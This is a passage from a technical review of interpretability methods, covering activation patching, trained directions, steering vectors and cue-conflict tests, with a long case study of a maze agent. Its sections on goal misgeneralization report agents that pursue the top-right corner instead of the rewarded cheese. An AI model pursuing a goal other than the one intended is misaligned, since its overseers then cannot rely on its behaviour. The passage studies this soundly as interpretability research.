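| The same, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased Mary's lead, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that lead. Leaving out the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, just as the patch in the small network depended on the first unit. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

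Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions cannot affect anything later in the network. Information about the names' order can easily reach those dimensions without going any further. They also found a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is very weak evidence of what the MLP learned.

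### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the evidence and the word "illusion". They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the percentage fall in the lead as a measure, because a patch that lowers an answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the lead by about half without changing the model's answer.

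That example is extreme, since GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of "Mary". A 46.7% fall from a lead of 3.5 logits is about 1.6 logits, which is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this size would change the answer. The two sides are partly measuring different outputs. Like colour in the toy network, the direction clearly affects the score but hardly affects the answer.

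Wu and colleagues object to Makelov and colleagues' test by applying it to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that is certainly genuine fails the test.

This result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse. Patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. However, the misleading v also passes the rescaled test. The output of this network depends on only one direction, so removing the part of v that does not affect the output, then rescaling, leaves the same (0, 2, 1)/√5.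 Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate the two directions in the small network, but not for the reason they give. The test is more informative in GPT-2, because an MLP with 768 outputs does not force every remainder onto a single line.

Makelov and colleagues also studied factual recall, changing the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The criticism is stronger here because they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only match the hypothesis "return the source's answer". Almost any network that gives an answer satisfies this hypothesis somewhere.

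The last disagreement is about how to interpret these directions. Wu and colleagues think they reflect how the network distributes information. Makelov and colleagues concede that their small network has no privileged set of axes, and that rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. In GPT-2, though, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. Otherwise, the MLP would have to contain two signals that almost exactly cancel, which they consider unlikely in layer after layer.

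For a claim about reliance, the −8% result matters more than the choice of word. Patching the whole MLP transfers everything the network computed there about the order of the names, yet Mary's lead does not fall. On balance, the network does not normally send this cue through the MLP, even if a trained direction there can change the output.

### When unnatural activations matter

A patched activation can be unnatural even if every number in it came from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce a point outside nearly any shape except a box aligned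 with the axes.

Grant and colleagues distinguish *harmless* from *pernicious* departures. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as when h3 is set to 1,000 in the toy network. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs, and so changes the output, either immediately or only in another context. Which departures count as pernicious depends on the claim. Activating a hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network normally uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction *can* control the answer.

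In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches relied on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful patches depended on them. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" in one task and between "is" and "are" in another.

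Rejecting patches that move the activations far from natural ones did not work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying the successes that used a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance. Those successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change in the activations change the decision.

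Training made the problem worse. When DAS could use a planted pathway that drove single neurons outside their natural range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on that pathway. On the verb task, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to about three quarters in one version of the Qwen2.5-7B experiment.

After a patch, Liu and Chen's check holds every later neuron within its range on natural inputs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision is lost. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches lost more than a typical natural margin, which is fairly reassuring for ordinary patching. In the planted models, the check caught 80–94% of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons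 was unnatural. It therefore can't rule out wrong-mechanism successes that rely on unnatural combinations.

The unmodified models produced one suspicious case. Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally find, and either the one direction or the four directions along which the activations vary most. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes DAS still achieved on the verb task then failed the check.

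### A part that outdoes the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, the trained direction reduced Mary's lead by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this excess can come from training the direction, so it does not establish that the direction isolates the cue from interfering information.

The toy network gives an example in which the site is h1 and h2, and the source differs from the base only in colour. Patching both units changes (1, 1) to (1, −1) and lowers the score from 3 to 1. Patching along only the single direction that lowers the score most, about (0.53, 0.85), changes the units to about (0.11, −0.45). The score falls to −0.24 and the answer flips. Colour never changes this network's answer when both cues are present. The patch flips it because it also lowers h1, the shape unit, although the two inputs have the same shape.

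Patching along the direction perpendicular to the first raises the score by 1.24, which exactly offsets the excess. The two changes, −3.24 and +1.24, add up to −2, the effect of patching the whole site. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up in this way whenever the output responds roughly linearly to the change. In that case, patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole site only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

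How far a part can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between the change in the activations and the direction that the output reads. If all pairs of inputs share that direction, the largest possible effect, divided by the effect of the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At θ = 0 the ratio is 1, so there is no excess. In the language models tested, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

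The direction DAS finds within this range depends on its training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as a direction makes the source's answer more probable. With this loss, the learned direction just before the output moved the answer 1.6 to 3 times as far as the whole state did (medians for 14 models). When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions from the same starting points to match the effect of replacing the input, the directions' effect was typically within 3% of that target. They changed only the loss, so it must account for most of the excess.

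Inside the network, DAS trained with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than whole-state patching, at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six smaller models. At 4,300 sites it moved the output, though usually very little, where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Much of the excess arose because the learned direction changed how strongly later positions attended to the patched one. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess, but only about 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

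These results change the meaning of some published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. This may be because of its training objective and not because it finds a more accurate location. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of whole-state patching at the same site and counting only the effect beyond that as the method's contribution. Where whole-state patching has no effect, a learned direction's success is not evidence that the network uses the site. The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so a direction with exactly the right effect might still carry a different cue.

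### Steering vectors

Patching needs a matching source for every input. Steering uses one vector for all of them. The commonest recipe collects activations at a site for two sets of inputs, one with a property and one without, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it).

The researcher then adds αv to the activations on new inputs, where a positive α pushes them towards the property and a negative α pushes them away from it. A patch sets the activations to a particular value, whereas steering shifts them by the same amount wherever they started, so adding v when the input already has the property takes the activations beyond their usual value.

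To isolate one cue, a steering vector must be computed from inputs in which the cues vary independently, as in a cue-conflict test. In the toy network, such inputs give a colour vector of (0, 2, 2). On the input with both cues at +1, α = −1 turns h2 from 1 to −1 and lowers the score from 3 to 1, as patching does. If a researcher instead computes the vector from the training set, where the two cues always agree, it is (2, 2, 2), and α = −1 lowers the score to −3. This supposed colour vector flips the answer at a natural strength, but mostly by changing the representation of shape.

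In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, an early study of steering in language models, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the same vector could shift a model's behaviour in the intended direction on some inputs and in the opposite direction on others. Part of this variation came from irrelevant features of the multiple-choice questions they used, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. An average effect can hide these differences, so it is better to report the effect on each input.

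A vector that detects a concept well may not be the best way to make a model express it. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for both tasks on two Gemma models. Difference-in-means vectors were among the best at detecting whether a concept was present, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that edited activations.

### From moving the output to normal use

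When steering works, the cue or behaviour is *able to affect* the output through that direction, in the sense defined at the start. It does not follow that the network normally uses the direction. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which a difference of means changes the answer by way of a unit that no natural input activates. Four activations feed three hidden units, and the answer is A if any hidden unit is active and B otherwise. The natural inputs are

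- A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

The third hidden unit adds the first two activations, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on all four inputs. The steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then outputs 0.5 while the other two stay at 0, so the third unit alone changes the answer to A, even though it plays no part when the network answers A on an unmodified input. Adding the same vector to the second B input produces A through the first hidden unit, as a real A input can.

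Several checks can strengthen the evidence that a network normally uses the steered feature. The first is to keep the steered activations within the range that real inputs produce along v. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by as much as 15, and success at such strengths is little evidence of how the network treats ordinary inputs. In the toy network, for example, colour flips the answer only when h2 lies outside its natural range.

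Steering in both directions also helps. If the network uses v to represent the property, adding v where the property is absent should have roughly the opposite effect to subtracting it where the property is present. A vector that only disrupts the network is unlikely to produce these opposite effects.

Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much effect any change of that size would have, but this is a weak control, as with erasure. A stricter control is a vector computed in the same way from scrambled labels or from an unrelated cue.

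Even together, these checks are not conclusive. Grant and colleagues' vector works in both directions, since subtracting it from either A input changes the answer to B, but it fails the range check. Although α is only 1, the first B input ends up with v·h = 0.75, and no natural input exceeds 0.5. The misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network passes both checks. Adding (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units for x = 1 changes the output to 5, and subtracting it from those for x = 5 changes the output to 1. Each time, the value along the direction is one that a real input produces. The problem is visible in the second unit, which is 0 on every real input but not after steering. Researchers should therefore examine the whole steered state and the units that respond to it, and compare steering with whole-state patching at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results are mildly encouraging.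 When they patched along differences of means, which are not trained to produce an effect, the total effect was 0.88 times that of whole-state patching. They swapped values rather than adding vectors, so the figure may not hold for steering.

The direction that drives a behaviour may also differ from the one that represents the concept most consistently. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studied language models that infer a task, such as giving a word's opposite, from examples in the prompt. The attention heads with the largest causal effect on the task mostly differed from those that represented the concept consistently across question formats. Vectors built from the causally important heads steered best when the format stayed the same, while vectors built from the consistent heads transferred better to new formats. A patching experiment on one format can therefore identify what drives the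 answer in that format but miss the representation shared across formats.

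## A maze agent tested from outside and inside

Patching and steering results are easier to judge when researchers have also run a cue-conflict test on the same network. A small maze-running agent is one of the clearest cases. In the game, the agent appears as a mouse that earns a reward and ends the run by reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes those that led to reward more likely.

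In one version the cheese always lay in the top-right corner, so the cheese and the corner were cues that led to the same square. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere after training, the agent ignored it and ran to the corner. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. They also trained networks on mazes where the cheese could lie anywhere in a square region in that corner. The wider the region, the more often the agent later found cheese placed at random, but it still used the corner as a cue unless the region was quite large.

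Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, chose the network trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. It sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns probabilities to moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. In training, it could head for the corner for most of the route, and the exact position of the cheese mattered only near the end.

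### Forks in the maze as conflict tests

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The agent starts in the bottom left, and its paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually begin together and split at a single fork, which Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. There, the agent has to move one way to reach the cheese and another to reach the corner. The ordinary maze generator produces this cue conflict, so researchers don't have to combine the cues artificially, as they do in an image of a cat with elephant skin. Only the position of the cheese is unfamiliar to the network.

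Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes that had no decision square because the cheese lay on the way to the corner, and mazes with the cheese in the 5×5 region where it appeared in training. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. In some of the other runs, it settled somewhere other than the corner.

They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to test whether a maze's layout predicts if the agent reaches the cheese. Always guessing that it does is right 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time on runs not used to fit it, which removes over a third of the errors. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when each distance was shorter. The last column of the table covers 13 networks, trained with cheese regions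 from 3×3 to 15×15.

| Distance | Accuracy without it | Sign of its weight in 13 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 75.9% | negative in all |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% | negative in all |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% | negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

These regressions are correlational because Mini and colleagues sampled mazes in which many properties vary together, rather than changing one distance while holding the rest fixed. The path distance and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.89, so the data can hardly separate their effects. Separating them matters because a planner that only counted steps would ignore straight-line distance, whereas Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness to the cheese attracts the agent. The evidence for that inference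 is weak, partly because leaving out this straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy on a second batch of 10,000 runs.

The recorded success rates are also hard to interpret because the agent draws each move at random from its probabilities, so a longer path gives it more chances to stray. If it makes the right move with probability 0.95 at every step, it completes 5 steps without a mistake 77% of the time, but 20 steps only 36% of the time. Longer paths could therefore have lower success rates even if distance did not affect the agent's choice at the fork.

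Editing a maze by hand changes the input directly, so it gives better evidence about whether the number of steps to the cheese affects the agent's behavior. Mini and colleagues show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths to the cheese, and the agent is far less likely to head for the cheese when the path is longer. But they illustrate this with only one pair of mazes.

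"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one prevails. The behaviour fits this description, but it would equally fit a single score that adds a pull from the cheese to a pull from the corner, with weights that depend on distance. Runs through mazes cannot distinguish the two, because both produce the same moves.

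### Eleven channels chosen by eye

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations, and each point on the grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the pattern of activations in 11 of the channels visibly moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive at the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

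This shows that the site contains information about the position of the cheese. Unlike a probe, inspection by eye has no error rate, and it finds only patterns that a person can recognise. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, viewed the channels of two layers in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks and found none that responded only at the cheese. They suggest that the network may ignore the cheese at that stage, or that deeper layers may pick it out. The results don't contradict each other, because a cue that is hard to see in one layer can be obvious in a later one.

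In the maze that Mini and colleagues use as their opening example, the agent passes up the cheese even though the channel marks its position. The network therefore detected the cheese, at least in that maze, and the agent missed it for some other reason.

### Swapping the channels between mazes

To test whether the network uses the 11 channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. In some tests, the other maze had different walls but its cheese was in the same place. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this swap should change nothing. In other tests, the cheese was somewhere else, and the agent should act as though the cheese had moved there. This is activation patching with the predictions made beforehand, as in an interchange intervention.

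Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with a different cheese position changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese position was the same. The gap is good evidence that the channels affect the choice through the position of the cheese. The 11% shows that they also carry other information that affects the choice, perhaps about the walls.

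Some swaps should leave the action unchanged, for example when the old and new cheese positions call for the same move, so the 40% is not a success rate for redirecting the agent. Expressing it as a share of the cheese's total influence would also require knowing how often moving the real cheese changes the action at the same squares.

A second measurement gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square and repeated the swaps with 11 channels picked at random from the rest.

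| Channels swapped | Same cheese position | Random cheese position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's position, the 0.88% should be close to zero, but it is higher than either figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind. Comparing the columns is more informative. A different cheese position adds 0.38 percentage points for the tracking channels and nothing for the random ones, so only the tracking channels respond specifically to the cheese.

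The changes are small partly because the average includes many squares with only one sensible move. A swap that reverses the agent's decision at one fork may barely change the average for the maze. It is better to measure at the decision square, where the agent must choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner.

### Redirecting the agent by hand

Mini and colleagues next inserted a false cheese position by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Channel 55 normally marks cheese with a value of about 0.6, so the edit was about nine times the natural strength. It shows that the channel can steer the agent, but not that it normally does.

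They measured success by the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

Here p₁ to p_t are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the t steps. With the real cheese removed from 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0, a much gentler edit, gave an average of 0.695.

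P is an average per step, not the chance of arriving, so a small difference in P can become a large one over a whole run. If P were 0.647 at each of ten steps, the agent would follow the direct path all the way 1.3% of the time, compared with about 2.6% if P were 0.695.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, since all information from the picture passes through this layer, so whatever the 11 channels lack must be in the other 117. But some of the missing effect may lie in the same 11 channels, because real cheese changes a whole pattern of activations in each channel, while the edit changes only one.

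Setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the agent's pursuit of the cheese, which is independent evidence that other channels hold copies of the information.

The edits worked best near the path from the start to the top-right corner. When the researchers edited seven of the channels, P was about 0.9 for targets on that path and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from it. Swapping activations gave similar results. The agent went to the marked spot when the activations came from a maze with cheese near the corner, but usually ignored that spot when the cheese had been far from the corner.

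This strengthens the behavioural finding that distance from the corner matters. In the regressions, mazes with cheese far from the corner may also have differed in other ways. Here the maze stayed the same and only the marked position changed, yet the agent still neglected targets far from the corner. Much of this evidence comes from individual mazes, but it is causal and agrees with the results of the 5,239 runs.

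### The cheese vector

Instead of choosing values by hand, Mini and colleagues also computed a steering vector for each maze by comparing two runs of the network. If A stands for the activations of the whole layer, the cheese vector is

v = A(maze, cheese, agent at start) − A(maze, no cheese, agent at start),

and the network then continues with

A′ = A(maze, cheese, agent's current square) + αv.

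With α = −1 and the agent still at the start, A′ is exactly what the network computes for the same maze without cheese, so the result is guaranteed. The experiment becomes informative once the agent moves, because v stays fixed while the picture changes.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The agent mostly went towards the corner instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its moves incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disturb the network.

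Adding the cheese vector v (α = +1) had no effect. The vector seems to signal that cheese is at a particular location, and subtracting it seems to remove that signal. If v represented a general drive to find cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more strongly.

Moving the vector between mazes supports this reading. A vector from one maze worked in another with entirely different walls if the cheese was within about two tiles of the same position. The vector from the maze generated from seed 0 had no effect in the maze from seed 3. Subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as hiding the cheese in several mazes, but not in the maze from seed 7, so "the agent no longer detects cheese there" is a good but incomplete description.

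Adding the vector may fail because the cheese is already marked, and a stronger mark makes no difference to later layers. Raising channel 55 far above its normal value made the hand edits more effective, which seems to contradict this explanation. But in those edits, ten other channels marked no cheese at the target, so channel 55 needed a higher value to make up for them. When the researchers edited all 11 channels, a strength of 1.0 was enough. Researchers could test this explanation by adding all 11 channels' natural patterns at a new location and increasing their strength step by step.

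### The top-right vector

For the other cue, Mini and colleagues could not simply remove the corner from the maze. They opened a corridor so that the agent could reach a square higher up in the top right, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the main text of the paper has the two terms the other way round, but the appendix states this order.)

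Adding the resulting vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner. In some mazes the unmodified agent stops short of the corner, and with the vector it goes all the way. Subtracting the vector did not make it avoid the corner. So the two vectors have opposite asymmetries:

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | no effect | far less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right | more corner-seeking | no effect |

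Making both effective edits at once produced both effects. Turner, a co-author of the paper, could not explain the asymmetries. Turner also found that the agent still behaved reasonably with the top-right vector at several times its natural strength, but its moves broke down at 20 times.

Mini and colleagues suppose that the network tracks a priority for going to the top right, and that the vector raises it. This is less secure than the account of the cheese vector, because the two mazes differ in their walls, so the vector may only encode that a corridor is open at a certain place. One of Turner's transfers fits that alternative quite well: a vector computed in a very small maze drew the agent to the centre of a large one. The game displays small mazes in the middle of the picture, so a vector tied to a position would have pointed there. Other transfers worked better. For example, a vector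 from seed 0 drew the agent to the corner in the maze from seed 2.

Turner also tried subtracting a cheese vector in the networks other than the 5×5 one that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked in nearly all those that ever leave their route for cheese, though less cleanly in some. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never leaves its route for cheese, so there was nothing to subtract.

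### Channels that point the way

The 11 channels halfway through the network mark where the cheese is, but they do not show how the network chooses between the cheese and the corner. A follow-up study examined the last convolutional layer, just before the part that produces the action.

It began with two mazes that differ in one wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations differed greatly between them and were high when the path led up. This held for other mazes with cheese in the training region. Channel 73 responded in the same way to paths that led right. The table covers decision squares where channel 73 was strongly active.

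| What happened | Cheese in training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent went right, towards the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| Agent went right, towards the corner | 0% | 65% |
| Agent did not go right | 2% | 2% |

The agent followed channel 73 equally well in both columns, but the destination changed. When the cues disagree, the channel more often gives the direction of the corner. Anyone who had studied only training mazes would have concluded that it represents the direction of the cheese.

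The follow-up then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel affects the agent's moves, but not that the edit repaired the agent's goal. Reaching cheese at the bottom of a maze rarely requires going up, so almost anything that discouraged upward moves might have helped.

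Goal misgeneralization in this network therefore seems to arise between the middle layer, which marks the cheese, and the last convolutional layer, where some channels give a direction that may belong to either cue. How the network turns the cheese's location into a direction is still unknown. In one maze, zeroing 16 important channels of the last convolutional layer at once greatly changed the agent's probabilities, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese, so the directions too are spread over many channels.

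### An agent with several targets

Some agents may not have a separate channel for each object. In Heist, a related game, the agent must collect up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, before it can take a gem. A later study trained a smaller network on this game and looked for channels devoted to each object, but found the same channels active for all of them, at different levels. When only the object at the end of a path changed, the activations over a whole run rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 in two layers.

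The researchers then built a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go to any of four objects first. In this conflict test, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still find its way through the maze. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first, but only 52% of the time.

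They propose that strongly negative activations mark regions the agent still has to visit and fade as it collects the objects. Raising all the activations would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This proposal does not explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key.

Setting a region's activations to zero is a better test of the explanation, because the network itself often produces zeros there once the agent has finished with the region. The agent then avoided the region every time, although the path was still open. Mini and colleagues' method thus carried over to Heist, but searching for one channel per object would have missed the mechanism. The finding comes mostly from one network at one stage of training.

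### Newer tests of the same kind

Most of the newer work has extended the part of the experiment that tests the agent from outside. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object with a given colour and shape, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

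The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to compute them. Shape usually guided the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a small test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different objects, so neither result gives a general ranking of shape and colour.

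Brown and Young also found that agents were still drawn to a goal from the first stage of training after the second stage had rewarded a different one. Something similar might explain why the cheese agent is drawn to the corner, if it learned to go there before it learned to look for the cheese. Their tests were only behavioural, so they don't show whether the older goal has its own channels.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the corner task with fixed-size mazes and a simpler way of placing walls. This version would be suitable for repeating the internal tests on newly trained agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies both kinds of test to a language model that moves across a grid. Probes recovered a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions, and the model's moves broadly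 agreed with it. The paper's activation patching experiments, which move either the agent or the goal, are still preliminary.

### Which claims needed both kinds of test

The maze runs were enough to show that the agent responds to both cues and follows the cheese more often. Knowledge of the network's interior could not have replaced these runs, because the 11 channels do not reveal how often the agent acts on them. Only the internal tests showed that the cheese's position is present halfway through the network and that changing it there can redirect the agent.

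The claim that the network *normally* uses these channels to choose its route depends on both the cue-conflict test and the internal intervention. The 40% and 11% come from a patch with natural activations, scored at a fork where the cues conflict. In a training maze, the same swap would have moved the marked cheese by at most a few squares within one corner, and the agent would usually have made the same move. Testing the agent at a fork without the patch could not have shown which activations mattered. Interpreting the last-layer channels also required both methods, since only conflict mazes showed that "right" did not always mean "towards the cheese".

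The search left the agent's attraction to the top-right corner largely unexplained. Mini and colleagues identified no channels for it, and their top-right vector may represent a corridor instead of a goal. They also didn't find everything that draws the agent to the cheese, since real cheese attracted it more strongly than their hand edits did. A direct test would patch all of the other 117 channels at once, using activations from the same maze with the cheese moved. If the agent still went to the new position, the missing influence would have to run through those channels. If it didn't, the 11 channels would have more influence than the hand edits indicated.

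## Classifiers and language models tested both ways

Researchers have rarely tested a network both ways as thoroughly as they tested the maze agent. Still, several studies of classifiers and language models change a cue in the input and then look for it in the same network's activations. The two tests agree in some of these studies, but in others the internal test fails to detect a cue that clearly affects the answer.

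### An early disagreement

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) asked whether image networks have concepts as the philosopher Jerry Fodor defined them. For Fodor, complex concepts consist of simpler ones, and concepts help to cause behaviour. The study predates LEACE and many newer methods, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the disagreement in a simple form.

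The study used artificial images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. A linear classifier predicted the class of each image from a network's final activations. Three of the networks were pretrained, and two were trained on these images.

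For the input test, Lovering and Pavlick chose 1,000 random sets of positions and sizes and drew each in every combination of layout, shape and edge, so two pictures drawn from the same set could differ only in shape. The networks classified about 98% of the pictures correctly, so changing the shape reliably changed the predicted class.

A harder version added colour as a competing cue. In training, 99% of the pictures in each class had that class's own colour, while in the test colour varied independently of class. The pretrained networks still scored 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Even when colour had matched the class in every training picture, they used the intended properties about half the time.

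In the first internal tests, linear probes for layout, shape and edge also worked on classes they had not been trained on, though accuracy fell to around 75% when each probe was trained on only one class per value of its property. Lovering and Pavlick then erased one property at a time with a single round of INLP. The probes mostly failed on the erased property and still worked on the other two.

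The last test measured the classifier's accuracy after the erasure. If the classifier depended on the erased representation of layout, it should get the layout right only a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, and still get the shape and edge right. In all five networks, accuracy on the erased property stayed far above chance. Further rounds of INLP lowered it but also damaged the other properties.

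Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier uses a separate representation of the whole combination, such as "horizontal ovals", while the probes detect its parts. They also acknowledge that the problem may have been INLP itself. Either way, the erasure was incomplete, because the classifier receives only the final activations. If it still distinguishes layouts, the edited activations must still contain the layout in a form it can use. One round of INLP removes only the most prominent directions. The failed test therefore shows that the erased directions were not essential to the answer, but not that the networks' representations of layout have no effect.

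A follow-up examined whether the networks detect the parts in early layers and combine them later. At each layer, a new classifier for the 18 classes was about as accurate as expected from the probes' combined accuracy. But on individual pictures, the classifier and the probes mostly made different mistakes until the final layer. When a probe mistook an oval for a rectangle, the classifier often didn't make the matching error. Lovering and Pavlick consider this inconclusive, because the classifier and the probes may both be guessing when a layer does not distinguish the shapes.

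### A background that moves out of reach

*Inference Dynamics* uses patching instead of erasure and repeats it at many depths. It studies a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on each of two datasets of composite pictures. In Waterbirds, cut-out birds stand on photographs of land or water, and in training the background matches the kind of bird 95% of the time. In UrbanCars, city and country cars appear with a background and an extra object, each of which matches the car 95% of the time.

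Every picture *x* has a partner *x′* with the same bird in the same position on the opposite kind of background. The paper calls this removing the cue, but it is closer to changing colour from +1 to −1 in the toy network than to setting it to 0. (For the extra object in UrbanCars, the partner really does lack the object.) If *z* is the logit of the class that the network predicted for the original picture, the effect of the change in the input is

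Δ = z(x) − z(x′).

The analysis keeps only pairs in which Δ is at least 0.5. The cue therefore affects the score in every pair, but it may not decide the answer.

The internal test patches activations from the partner's run into the original run, one layer at a time and only at the cue's location. If z_l is the logit after patching layer *l*, then

W_l = (z(x) − z_l) / (z(x) − z(x′)).

As with other patching effects, a value of 1 means the patch has the same effect as changing the picture. Suppose the logit for "waterbird" is 6 with a lake background and 2 with a forest background. If patching an early layer lowers it from 6 to 2.4, W_l is 3.6/4 = 0.9, so replacing the background's activations has nearly the same effect as replacing the background itself. If patching a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, W_l is 0.1, even though replacing the background still lowers the logit by 4.

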